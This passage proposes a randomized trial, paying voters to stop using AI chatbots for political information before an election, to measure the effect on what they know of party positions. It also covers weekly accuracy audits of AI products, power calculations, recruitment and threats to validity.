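1. Before the campaign, researchers choose twelve policy statements and get each of the seven parties' official answers, which makes 84 positions.
2. They survey a random sample of 4,000 voters and ask whether they have used a chatbot for political information in the past four weeks. If 13% have, the margin of error is about 1 point.
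3. They recruit 5,200 people who do use chatbots this way and quiz each of them on half of the positions.
4. For the six weeks before the vote, they pay a random half not to use AI for politics. A browser extension hides AI Overviews and records where these people search instead. The other half get the same treatment for the first week only.
5. Every week, they put all 84 positions to four widely used AI products in three wordings, about 1,000 questions in total, some of them as loosely phrased as a voter's.
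6. In the last three days before the vote, they give everyone an unaided quiz on the other half of the positions. They repeat part of it two weeks later.

The sample allows for about 15% of people dropping out, leaving 2,200 in each group. If payment cuts AI use for politics by 60 percentage points, and AI users know 0.1 standard deviations more than they would without it, the groups will differ by 0.06 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.6 and multiplying by 13% gives an effect on the electorate of 0.013 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.009 either way. The search records would show how many people turned to another source and how many looked up nothing.

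Recruitment would be the hardest part. If 13% of voters qualify and a quarter of those agree to take part, the researchers would have to contact and screen about 160,000 people. Those who agree would probably be more interested in politics than other AI users, and might rely on AI less. The researchers could compare them with the AI users in the random sample and weight the results to correct for differences, but they could only weight on characteristics they had measured.

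Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a browser extension on someone's computer will not record her using ChatGPT on her phone. Being paid to avoid AI may also make people more attentive to how they research the election, so they might learn more from ordinary search than they otherwise would. That would make AI look worse than it is.

A six-week pause in AI use doesn't recreate a world without AI. Some people who have relied on chatbots for years may no longer know which websites compare the parties, and newspapers that have lost readers to AI won't restore their coverage for the length of a trial. Like every trial on individuals, this design also leaves out spillovers. Researchers could add a district trial to measure local spillovers, at several times the cost.

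The sample is also large enough only if users gain at least 0.1 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.05, the trial needs four times as many people, about 8,700 in each group. A gain that small would raise the average of the whole electorate by less than 0.007 standard deviations. The audit and the results for individual positions could still reveal a mistake shared by hundreds of thousands of voters.
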